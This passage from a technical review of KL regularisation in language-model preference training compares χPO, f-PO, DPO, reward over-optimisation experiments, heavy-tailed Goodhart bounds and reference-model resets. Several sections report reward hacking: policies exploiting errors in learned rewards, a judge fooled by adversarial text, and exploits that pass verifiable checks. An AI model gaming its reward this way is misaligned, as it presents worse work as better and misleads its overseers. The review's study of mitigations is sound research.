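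KL gives no such limit. If a policy moves 1 per cent of its probability to a response that the reference model produces once in 100 million samples, the reverse KL is only about 0.13, but the bound on the error rises about 100-fold. The bound is tight, because an error of 1 on that response would contribute 0.0001 to the typical error under the reference model and 0.01, or 100 times as much, to the policy's average error.

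Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u, where u is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The logarithm is needed to meet f-DPO's condition at u = 0, but the guarantee also holds if the logarithm has a smaller positive weight. Because u can be very large for long responses, they clip the difference between the two implicit rewards at twice the largest possible reward, R_max. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, a pair stops contributing to the gradient once the preferred response is about 37 times as likely as under the reference model, if the rejected response's probability hasn't changed.

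Under the optimal policy for this combined penalty, u is at most about 1 + R_max/β. With KL alone, it can reach about exp(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The reference model generated both responses in every pair.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R_max.
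- The network can represent the optimal policy for the combined penalty.
- The differences between implicit rewards never exceed some number V.

With a well-chosen β, the trained policy then falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times

V exp(2R_max) √(C log(N/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is the average of u over the comparison policy's own samples. C is small when the reference model often gives the responses the comparison policy favours. The data therefore need to cover only the comparison policy, while the known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The bound is loose in practice, since R_max = 5 already makes the exponential 22,000. Nobody knows how to find the best β from the data.

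A constructed example shows what the guarantee prevents. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n). One of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The rest of the time, the model gives a fourth response, also worth 0. With n = 100, about 13 per cent of datasets contain neither rare response, so the learner has to guess which one is good.

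If it guesses wrongly, DPO's optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare response 60 per cent of the time and has an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. χPO gives that response 3 per cent of the time and averages 0.47. Raising β to 0.2 brings DPO up to 0.42, so tuning recovers much of the loss at this size. As n grows, however, DPO approaches the safe response's reward exponentially more slowly than χPO, even with the best β for each. Adding a supervised term to DPO does not fix this example.

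Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia-1b to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. These are the win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

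With the standard settings in the top row, the difference is well within the noise. χPO's main benefit is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen β, but some of that robustness comes from restraining the policy more than DPO does at the same β. Its best score is no better than a well-tuned DPO's. The retest by Kim and colleagues also gave mixed results. The χ² version beat DPO on dialogue (see the previous table), but on Reddit summaries with GPT-J, a larger model, it scored 46 per cent against DPO's 47.

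### Measuring distance from the target instead

Kim and colleagues object that every f-DPO loss changes the optimal policy as well as how training approaches it. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual KL-penalised optimum π* and changes how the loss measures the policy's distance from it. Here, ordinary DPO minimises the forward KL, averaged over π*, and the earlier method EXO minimises the reverse KL. (The paper swaps these two names.) Since the optimum is the same for every divergence, the choice matters only when the network cannot represent π* or training does not reach it.

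On the dialogue dataset, f-PO with an α-divergence beat the preferred responses 56 per cent of the time, compared with 51 for EXO and 37 for DPO. Han and colleagues took the EXO and DPO scores from an earlier paper. When Kim and colleagues trained every method from the same starting model, DPO scored 48.5, EXO 49.5 and the best f-PO version 54.5, so most of f-PO's advantage over DPO disappeared. All the f-PO versions had lower entropy than DPO. Kim and colleagues also point out that the simple version for preference pairs no longer guarantees the original optimum.

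Results on chat benchmarks depend less on the divergence. Han and colleagues combined f-PO with SimPO's length-averaged reward, which has no reference model, and reported the best result over a range of α. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than SimPO's.

### Does reverse KL seek a single mode?

A common argument for forward KL is that it is "mass-covering", while reverse KL is "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The classic illustration fits one bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both and the gap between them.

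*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues) argues that this intuition does not carry over to reward maximisation with a penalty. The direction of the KL matters for the bell curve because it cannot match two peaks, whereas a sufficiently flexible model can match the target exactly, making both KLs zero. The penalty also measures distance from the reference model, not from the target. Training with a reverse-KL penalty still minimises a reverse KL to π*, but π* can have many peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward-KL penalty does not in general minimise a forward KL to any fixed target.

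They conclude that the rewards, the reference probabilities and β matter more for diversity than the direction of the KL. With a reverse-KL penalty and a typical β of 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When the rewards are equal, both forward and reverse KL preserve the reference model's odds. The general coefficient extends this to every f-divergence with a strictly increasing f′, because equal rewards then require equal values of u. Switching between these divergences therefore cannot make a rare correct answer more common relative to a familiar one with the same reward.

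Forward KL preserves low-scoring responses better than reverse KL when β is small. At β = 0.1 in the three-response example, the forward KL optimum gives A and B about 3 per cent each, while reverse KL gives A a probability of about 1 in 80 million. But forward KL covers whatever the reference model produces, regardless of quality, and A is the worst of the three responses.

Forward KL can also allow far more concentration on new responses than reverse KL. If we add a response D with a reward of 3 and a reference probability of one in a million, then at β = 1 the reverse-KL optimum produces D about once in 100,000 samples, while the forward-KL optimum produces it 55 per cent of the time. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) uses a forward-KL penalty with verifiable rewards to encourage such exploration. With a learned reward model, D could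 just as easily be nonsense with a mistakenly high reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The penalty didn't protect diversity, but the result only partly fits their explanation. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum should keep the starting model's odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, training made one answer more likely than it would be at the optimum.

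Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards and leaves the divergence alone. It picks the good response z that the reference model finds most likely, then gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

If a checker accepts both B and C and β is 0.5, B keeps its reward of 1 and C's reward rises to 1.55. The reference model is three times as likely to produce B as C, and the higher reward for C cancels this difference, so the optimal policy produces both equally often. In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned to produce the two answers almost equally often.

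GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA with a learned reward model, training Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts. GRPO averaged 1.32 on the test prompts under a different reward model, compared with 1.45 for MARA with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL. With standard errors of about 0.1, only the forward-KL result is a clear improvement. MARA with forward KL also produced more distinct kinds of answer per prompt, 4.6 against 4.0, but did not improve on a measure of diversity in meaning. Using MARA with a learned reward carries a risk because it increases the reward for high-scoring responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, and a reward model's errors tend to be largest on such responses.

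### Other explanations for the collapse

Researchers still disagree about the direction of the KL. Training with verifiable rewards often improves a model's first attempt while reducing its success over many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the field has neglected the choice of divergence as a remedy for this and for the loss of earlier skills. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) blames reverse KL more directly, arguing that it reinforces the first successful solution that training finds. This argument is better read as a claim about the path towards the target, because a policy that samples only its own responses gets no signal from solutions it has stopped producing. It can't apply to GRPO's original penalty, which already has a forward-KL gradient by accident.

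Evidence from mathematics training doesn't settle whether forward or reverse KL is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. A forward KL to the reference model protects old behaviour, but a forward KL to new training data does not. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as minimising the second kind, which can pull probability away from old skills to cover the new examples, whereas reinforcement learning can leave those skills alone.

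*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to reward maximisation rather than to KL, which counteracts it. The three-response example shows how this can happen when a checker accepts both B and C. Their advantages are equal, but B starts three times as likely as C, so its softmax score at first rises three times as fast. If training follows this gradient without a penalty until 99 per cent of answers are correct, B ends up about 24 times as likely as C. This could explain why the 1-or-2 runs collapsed further than their objective required.

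The paper's alternative, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability p of reaching it. The trainer has to treat 1/p as a constant, because otherwise it cancels the p in the expected reward and leaves nothing to optimise. The average gradient is then Σ r ∇log p, which leads to a policy that reaches each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. In the checker example, B and C would each get half of the probability. A KL penalty then moves the policy from these proportions towards the reference model's, and no longer has to prevent collapse. The drawback is that the gradient is noisy, because the scaling multiplies the reward by a thousand for an outcome that the policy reaches once in a thousand attempts.

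## Whether closeness to the reference prevents reward over-optimisation

Developers also use a KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. The evidence only partly supports this use. A penalty can stop the policy from drifting further from the reference model before much damage occurs, but in the founding experiment on the subject, it did not improve the responses at any given distance from that model.

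### Rising reward and falling quality

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that mostly come from the reference model or one like it. It can rank such responses fairly well by relying on features that usually accompany quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as a hypothetical example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. Training the policy would then produce overlong answers, which the researchers had seen in other experiments.

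The three-response example can show the effect on quality. Suppose that C, which the reward model scores at 2, is really worth 0, and that the scores for A and B are correct. The optimal policies then have these averages:

| β | KL from reference | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
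| Near zero | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0 |

True quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 0.24 from the reference model, and by 1.06 it is lower than before training. The learned reward rises throughout, so it does not reveal this decline. Researchers therefore plot both against the KL divergence to see how far the policy can move before true quality starts to fall.

Random noise in the reward would not cause such a fall. If the learned reward is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, selecting responses with one more point of reward still raises quality by half a point. Gao and colleagues conclude that other errors must cause the fall in quality, and they attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

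### The gold reward model experiment

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies.

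They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, at first without a KL penalty. Writing d for the square root of the KL, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, they found that the gold score followed

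- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The starting model's score is zero on this scale. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Once a curve falls below zero, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

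One of their prompts is a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one ranked highest by a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, the one ranked highest described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

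Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly and peaked higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other.

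The researchers then added KL penalties of various strengths to the reward, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have. At a given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores.

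The formula for π* helps explain this result. Among all policies at the same KL, π* has the highest learned reward. A penalty therefore encourages the policy to gain as much learned reward as possible for each unit of KL, but the objective doesn't distinguish real gains from errors in the learned reward. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be sensitive to training settings, so it doesn't prove that a penalty can never improve the curve.

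### Tests with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the penalty test on general chat instructions. Their gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to predict these scores without reasoning first, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO, with this model as the judge. Every run ended in similar reward hacking, at KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Across their experiments, larger non-reasoning judges delayed the hacking and raised the peak gold score, but did not prevent the score from then falling.

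This is a useful replication with a learned reward but not a very strong test of the penalty. The researchers put the penalty in the loss. If they used GRPO's usual k3 estimator, the penalty could never lower a token's coefficient by more than 0.1. They also plotted scores against training steps, so the results don't show whether the penalty changed the gold score at a given KL. The gold judge was fallible too, since other policies in the study learned to get high scores from it with adversarial text.

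A penalty can also keep training from correcting a flaw in the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports such a case with verifiable rewards. Training reduced the share of exploits among the answers that passed the check, but raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent. The odds formula predicts this, because the optimal policy keeps responses with equal rewards in the same proportions as the starting model.

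Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe KL should depend on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. Two limits apply to the gain in true reward:

- A policy with a KL of K from the reference can gain at most s√(2K).
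- A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, choosing the best of those covered gains at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model can add little true reward and increases the risk of over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of KL. The model is pessimistic in one respect. It treats rewards as independent, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise.

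The experiments nevertheless matched the predicted dependence on data. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With noiseless labels, the peak gain in gold reward rose almost linearly with √log M, which accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. A linear fit in log M was almost as good. Reweighting the samples by exp(r/β), which approximates π*, gave the same pattern. Preference data therefore has steeply diminishing returns here, because 500 times as many comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. However, the experiments did not train a policy, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning reaches these peaks.

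### The same curve with DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its results can also worsen as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. SLiC's gradient coefficient stays constant until the implicit rewards differ by 1, then drops to zero. In place of a gold score, they used the models' win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

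With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with a small β, which allowed the policy to move furthest, typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and their win rates then fell while the KL kept growing. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in the square root of the KL fitted about as well as their formula, so the results support a hump-shaped curve but don't single out that formula.

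The 1-billion-parameter model reached the highest KLs and over-optimised almost immediately. Larger models were more robust, and the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. IPO also kept models closer to the reference model at the same β, as expected from its finite target.

The cause differs somewhat from that in ordinary reinforcement learning, because DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new text. Instead, probability can drift to responses that appear in no preference pair. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a single preference pair in a small tree of choices, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the training data. In the language-model runs, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC, so developers can't rely on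 that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

Too much regularisation can also be the main problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO for creative writing. The current policy wrote new pairs of stories, and a language model chose the better story in each pair. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, and the smallest gave the best results. Among the checkpoints with KL estimates, the peak gold rating was 1,122 Elo points at β = 0.002, compared with 357 at β = 0.1.

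The estimated KLs at those peaks were 0.89 and 0.06, so a large β probably held the policy back long before over-optimisation became a risk. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL values, which are too imprecise to identify a safe limit. A high gold rating is also an imperfect sign of good writing. At the peak of another run, with a policy and judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94 per cent of the stories had the same opening line.

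### Very high reward at a tiny KL

The experiments don't show whether a small enough KL is always safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it isn't if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

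Their construction changes the reference model very slightly. For a high threshold t, it raises the total probability of responses with a learned reward above t to 10/t, scaling all of them by the same factor, and scales down the remaining responses to compensate. These rare responses then add at least about 10 to the average reward, however large t is. The table compares the resulting KL divergence for two reward distributions. The reference model's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−t) in the light-tailed one.

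| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The KL is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old one. With the heavy tail, that logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero. With the light tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which offsets the falling probability and keeps the KL from shrinking to zero.

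In the last row, the policy differs from the reference model in only one response in 100,000. If the extreme rewards are errors, the average true quality hardly changes. No value of β prevents this, because the gain in reward stays above 10 while the penalty becomes negligible. Replacing 10 with larger numbers makes the gain arbitrarily large. For the same reason, the normalising total Z in the formula for π* is infinite, and no optimal policy exists.

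The argument fails if the reward has an upper limit, since a response that appears once in 100,000 samples can then add very little to the average. It also fails if the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β towards zero then raises the average true quality without limit.

Both conditions matter. In one of their examples of dependence, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, but the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with a quality between −1 and 1. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2, mediocre responses get nearly all the highest scores. Selecting harder for the learned reward cannot push the average quality much above 1, even though both distributions are light-tailed.

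The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly appeared to be light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution. A search for adversarial text found inputs with higher scores, but they were so improbable that using the best of them 1 per cent of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 units and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so worse cases may exist.

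The proof also shows only that such policies exist, which doesn't mean training is likely to find them. In the last row of the table, the heavy-tailed responses have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference model, so training on sampled responses would almost certainly never include one. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary training to increase the KL instead of approaching this limit. They attribute the falling gold scores in earlier experiments to errors that depend on true quality, and their measurements make this explanation seem more plausible than heavy tails.

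### Restraining something else

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a tighter KL limit still leaves the policy optimising the wrong reward. Other methods change the distance measure, correct the reward, or avoid responses where the reward is fragile.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises changes in state occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Steering at a slightly different angle at every moment barely changes a driver's individual actions, but it can take the car off the road. The method assumes that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation c under the reference policy, and measures the change in occupancy with the χ² divergence, D.

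The guarantee follows from splitting the learned reward into two parts. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the learned reward is c times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − c²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most √(1 − c²) × √(2D). Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in learned reward − √(1 − c²) × √(2D)] / c.

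With c = 0.8, a gain of 1 in learned reward guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 if D is 0.5. If D is 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy might have become worse. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the weight of the penalty as the learned reward's standard deviation times √(1 − c²), so a more accurate reward needs a weaker penalty.

The χ² divergence also rules out the heavy-tailed construction when the reward has a finite variance. At t = 1,000 in the earlier example, the KL is 0.15 but the χ² divergence is about 50,000. In the test environments of *Correlated Proxies*, penalties on occupancy led to higher true reward than penalties on individual actions, and χ² was less sensitive than KL to the penalty weight. The advantage of penalising occupancy may be smaller for language models, because the text so far records every earlier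 choice. The occupancy of finished responses is therefore the policy's distribution over responses, and a χ² penalty on it resembles the one behind χPO's guarantee.

Ensembles of reward models correct the reward directly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree, for example by taking the lowest score. If one of three models scores a response at 0 and the others score it at 2, taking the lowest score gives a reward of 0, which removes the incentive to produce that response however far the policy is from the reference model. An ensemble can't help if all its models make the same mistake.

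With best-of-n sampling, cautious ensembles showed no over-optimisation, whereas simply averaging the scores led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. The penalty can therefore help even if it isn't sufficient alone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the resources an ensemble needs by giving one reward model three output layers. This model reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

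*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the reward. If the reward jumps between two similar responses while true quality changes smoothly, the reward must be wrong for at least one of them, so staying in flat regions should avoid some errors. A trainer can estimate the penalty's gradient by computing the policy gradient again at slightly shifted parameters.

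With learned rewards, their method achieved higher win rates than a KL penalty, according to a GPT judge. In a mathematics experiment with a language model as the judge, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge, and the new penalty prevented the collapse in true reward. The theory assumes normally distributed, continuous actions instead of tokens, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adjusts the gradient coefficient, weighting each response by how robust the sign of its advantage is.

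Early stopping is the simplest substitute for a KL penalty. If the penalty only determines where the policy stops on the same curve, as Gao and colleagues found, stopping an unpenalised run at that point gives the same gold score with less compute. The DPO results also suggest saving checkpoints well before the end of the first epoch. Both early stopping and choosing β require an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements, because the learned reward keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

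Developers can also collect new preferences from the current policy and retrain the reward model, which moves the region where its scores are reliable. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining therefore adds bd log k to the score. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4bd, and each further doubling would add another 0.7bd. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

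## Setting the penalty's strength, moving the reference, or dropping both

A developer who uses a KL penalty has to choose its weight, β, and the reference model. Neither choice follows from theory. Developers usually try several values of β or let software adjust it during training. Some also replace the reference model partway through, and many who train on verifiable rewards now use no KL penalty at all.

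### Fixed weights and target distances

The simplest way to set the penalty's strength, β, is to try several fixed values and compare the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports this comparison for InstructGPT, using a learned reward and human ratings of the final models. Setting β to 0 or 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. These runs included the extra term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, so including it did not remove the need for the penalty.

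Much smaller values are common with verifiable rewards. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used 0.0001 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Recipe | Reward | Where the penalty enters | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Learned | Reward | 0.03 and 0.1 |
| InstructGPT | Learned | Reward | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| DeepSeekMath | Learned | Loss | 0.04 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Verifiable | Loss | 0.0001 |

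We can't use these values of β to rank how strongly the recipes restrain the policy, because the same β has less effect when the rewards are on a larger scale, and the penalty's placement also matters. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token response has a log-ratio of 0.01. A penalty in the reward subtracts 10β from the first token's coefficient, because it includes the log-ratios of all the later tokens, whereas a token-level penalty in the loss subtracts about 0.01β.

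Even at a fixed β, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β after each update:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

With a target of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), a measured KL of 11 gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1 per cent. A KL of 15 would give e = 0.5, but the limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. The experiments used targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text.

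A target KL removes the problem of reward scale. In the three-response example, a target of 0.30 corresponds to β = 1. If every reward doubles, the controller should settle at β = 2 and the optimal policy stays the same. But how strict a target is depends on response length. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations were 24 tokens long, so a target of 10 nats allowed about 0.4 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the same target would allow only 0.01.

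The controller is also slow. Every run starts at a KL of zero, so β falls by 2 per cent per update until the KL gets near the target. After 100 such updates, β is at 13 per cent of its initial value, and doubling it from there takes at least 35 updates. If the policy moves quickly during that time, it can overshoot the target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive controller, starting from β = 0.05, in which the reward began to drop midway. The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward, as one would expect if the controller reacted too late.

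Adaptive control has since become less common. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, the slides that accompany his book, that most developers have gone back to a small fixed β or use no penalty. The popular training library TRL has removed its adaptive controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

### Resetting the reference model

With a fixed reference, training moves towards a fixed optimum, π*. As the policy approaches π*, its average update shrinks to zero, even if a different policy could still earn more reward. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs with verifiable rewards, addresses this by resetting the reference. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. ProRL's successor, *Scaling Up RL*, also resets the reference.

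In a reset, the trainer copies the current policy into the reference model, then clears the optimiser's state, which consists of the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each step. All the log-ratios are now zero, so the next update depends only on the reward.

The formula for π* gives the effect of repeated resets exactly, provided each stage of training reaches its optimum. The first stage ends at a policy π₁ proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If π₁ becomes the reference, the second stage ends at a policy proportional to

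π₁ exp(r/β), which is proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β).

After k stages, the policy is the same as if it had been optimised against the original reference model with a weight of β/k. Resetting the reference therefore amounts to lowering β in steps.

At β = 1 in the three-response example, the first stage ends with C at 34 per cent and a KL of 0.30 from the original model. C rises to 66 per cent after one reset and 98 per cent after four. At the end of the second stage, the KL is 0.24 from the new reference but 1.06 from the original. A developer who tracked only the KL from the current reference would see 0.30 and then 0.24, which add up to about half of the drift from the original model.

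If the reference is reset during training, the penalty no longer limits the policy's total drift. With a fixed reference, any policy that scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective has a KL of at most R/β from it, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. After each reset, the same limit applies only to the KL from the new reference. At β = 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1, however, the limit is already 10,000 nats, so resetting removes little protection.

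Whether the extra drift does harm depends on how accurate the reward is. If the reward model scores C at 2 but C is really worth 0, one reset lowers the true quality from 0.38 to 0.27. With a reliable answer checker, a reset can let a weak model improve much further from its starting point. In an earlier example with β = 0.3, a model that began with 1 per cent correct answers could reach at most 22 per cent. One reset raises that limit to 89 per cent.

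*Scaling Up RL* trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger one's outputs, in eight consecutive runs on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and, later, instruction following. Extending the first run made the model's score on Codeforces programming problems fall sharply. After the reference and optimiser were reset, validation scores kept improving with the same settings. The final model gained 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles.

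This is good evidence that resets can rescue a long run, but why they work is less certain. The penalty was the k3 estimator in the loss. At β = 0.0001, it can never lower a token's coefficient by more than 0.0001, and it adds as much as 1 only when the token has become about 10,000 times rarer than under the reference. An occasional huge update like this could explain the sudden jumps in KL that the team saw. Clearing the optimiser's state would also help a run recover from such an update, and the team did not test that separately from moving the reference. Other stages also changed the training data, the reward or the number of samples.

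### Moving references in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to DPO and called the result TR-DPO. One version copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. The other updates the reference gradually, setting its parameters after each step to α times the policy's parameters plus 1 − α times the reference's previous ones.

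In DPO, resetting the reference restores the gradient coefficient on each preference pair. At β = 0.5, a pair with a gap of 10 between its log-ratios has a coefficient of only 0.003. A reset returns the gap to zero and the coefficient to 0.25, so training resumes on a pair that had almost stopped affecting the policy. With gradual updates at α = 0.6, the reference stays within about two steps of the policy, so the gap remains small and the coefficients are always close to their initial value of β/2. The original model accounts for only 1 per cent of the reference after five steps.

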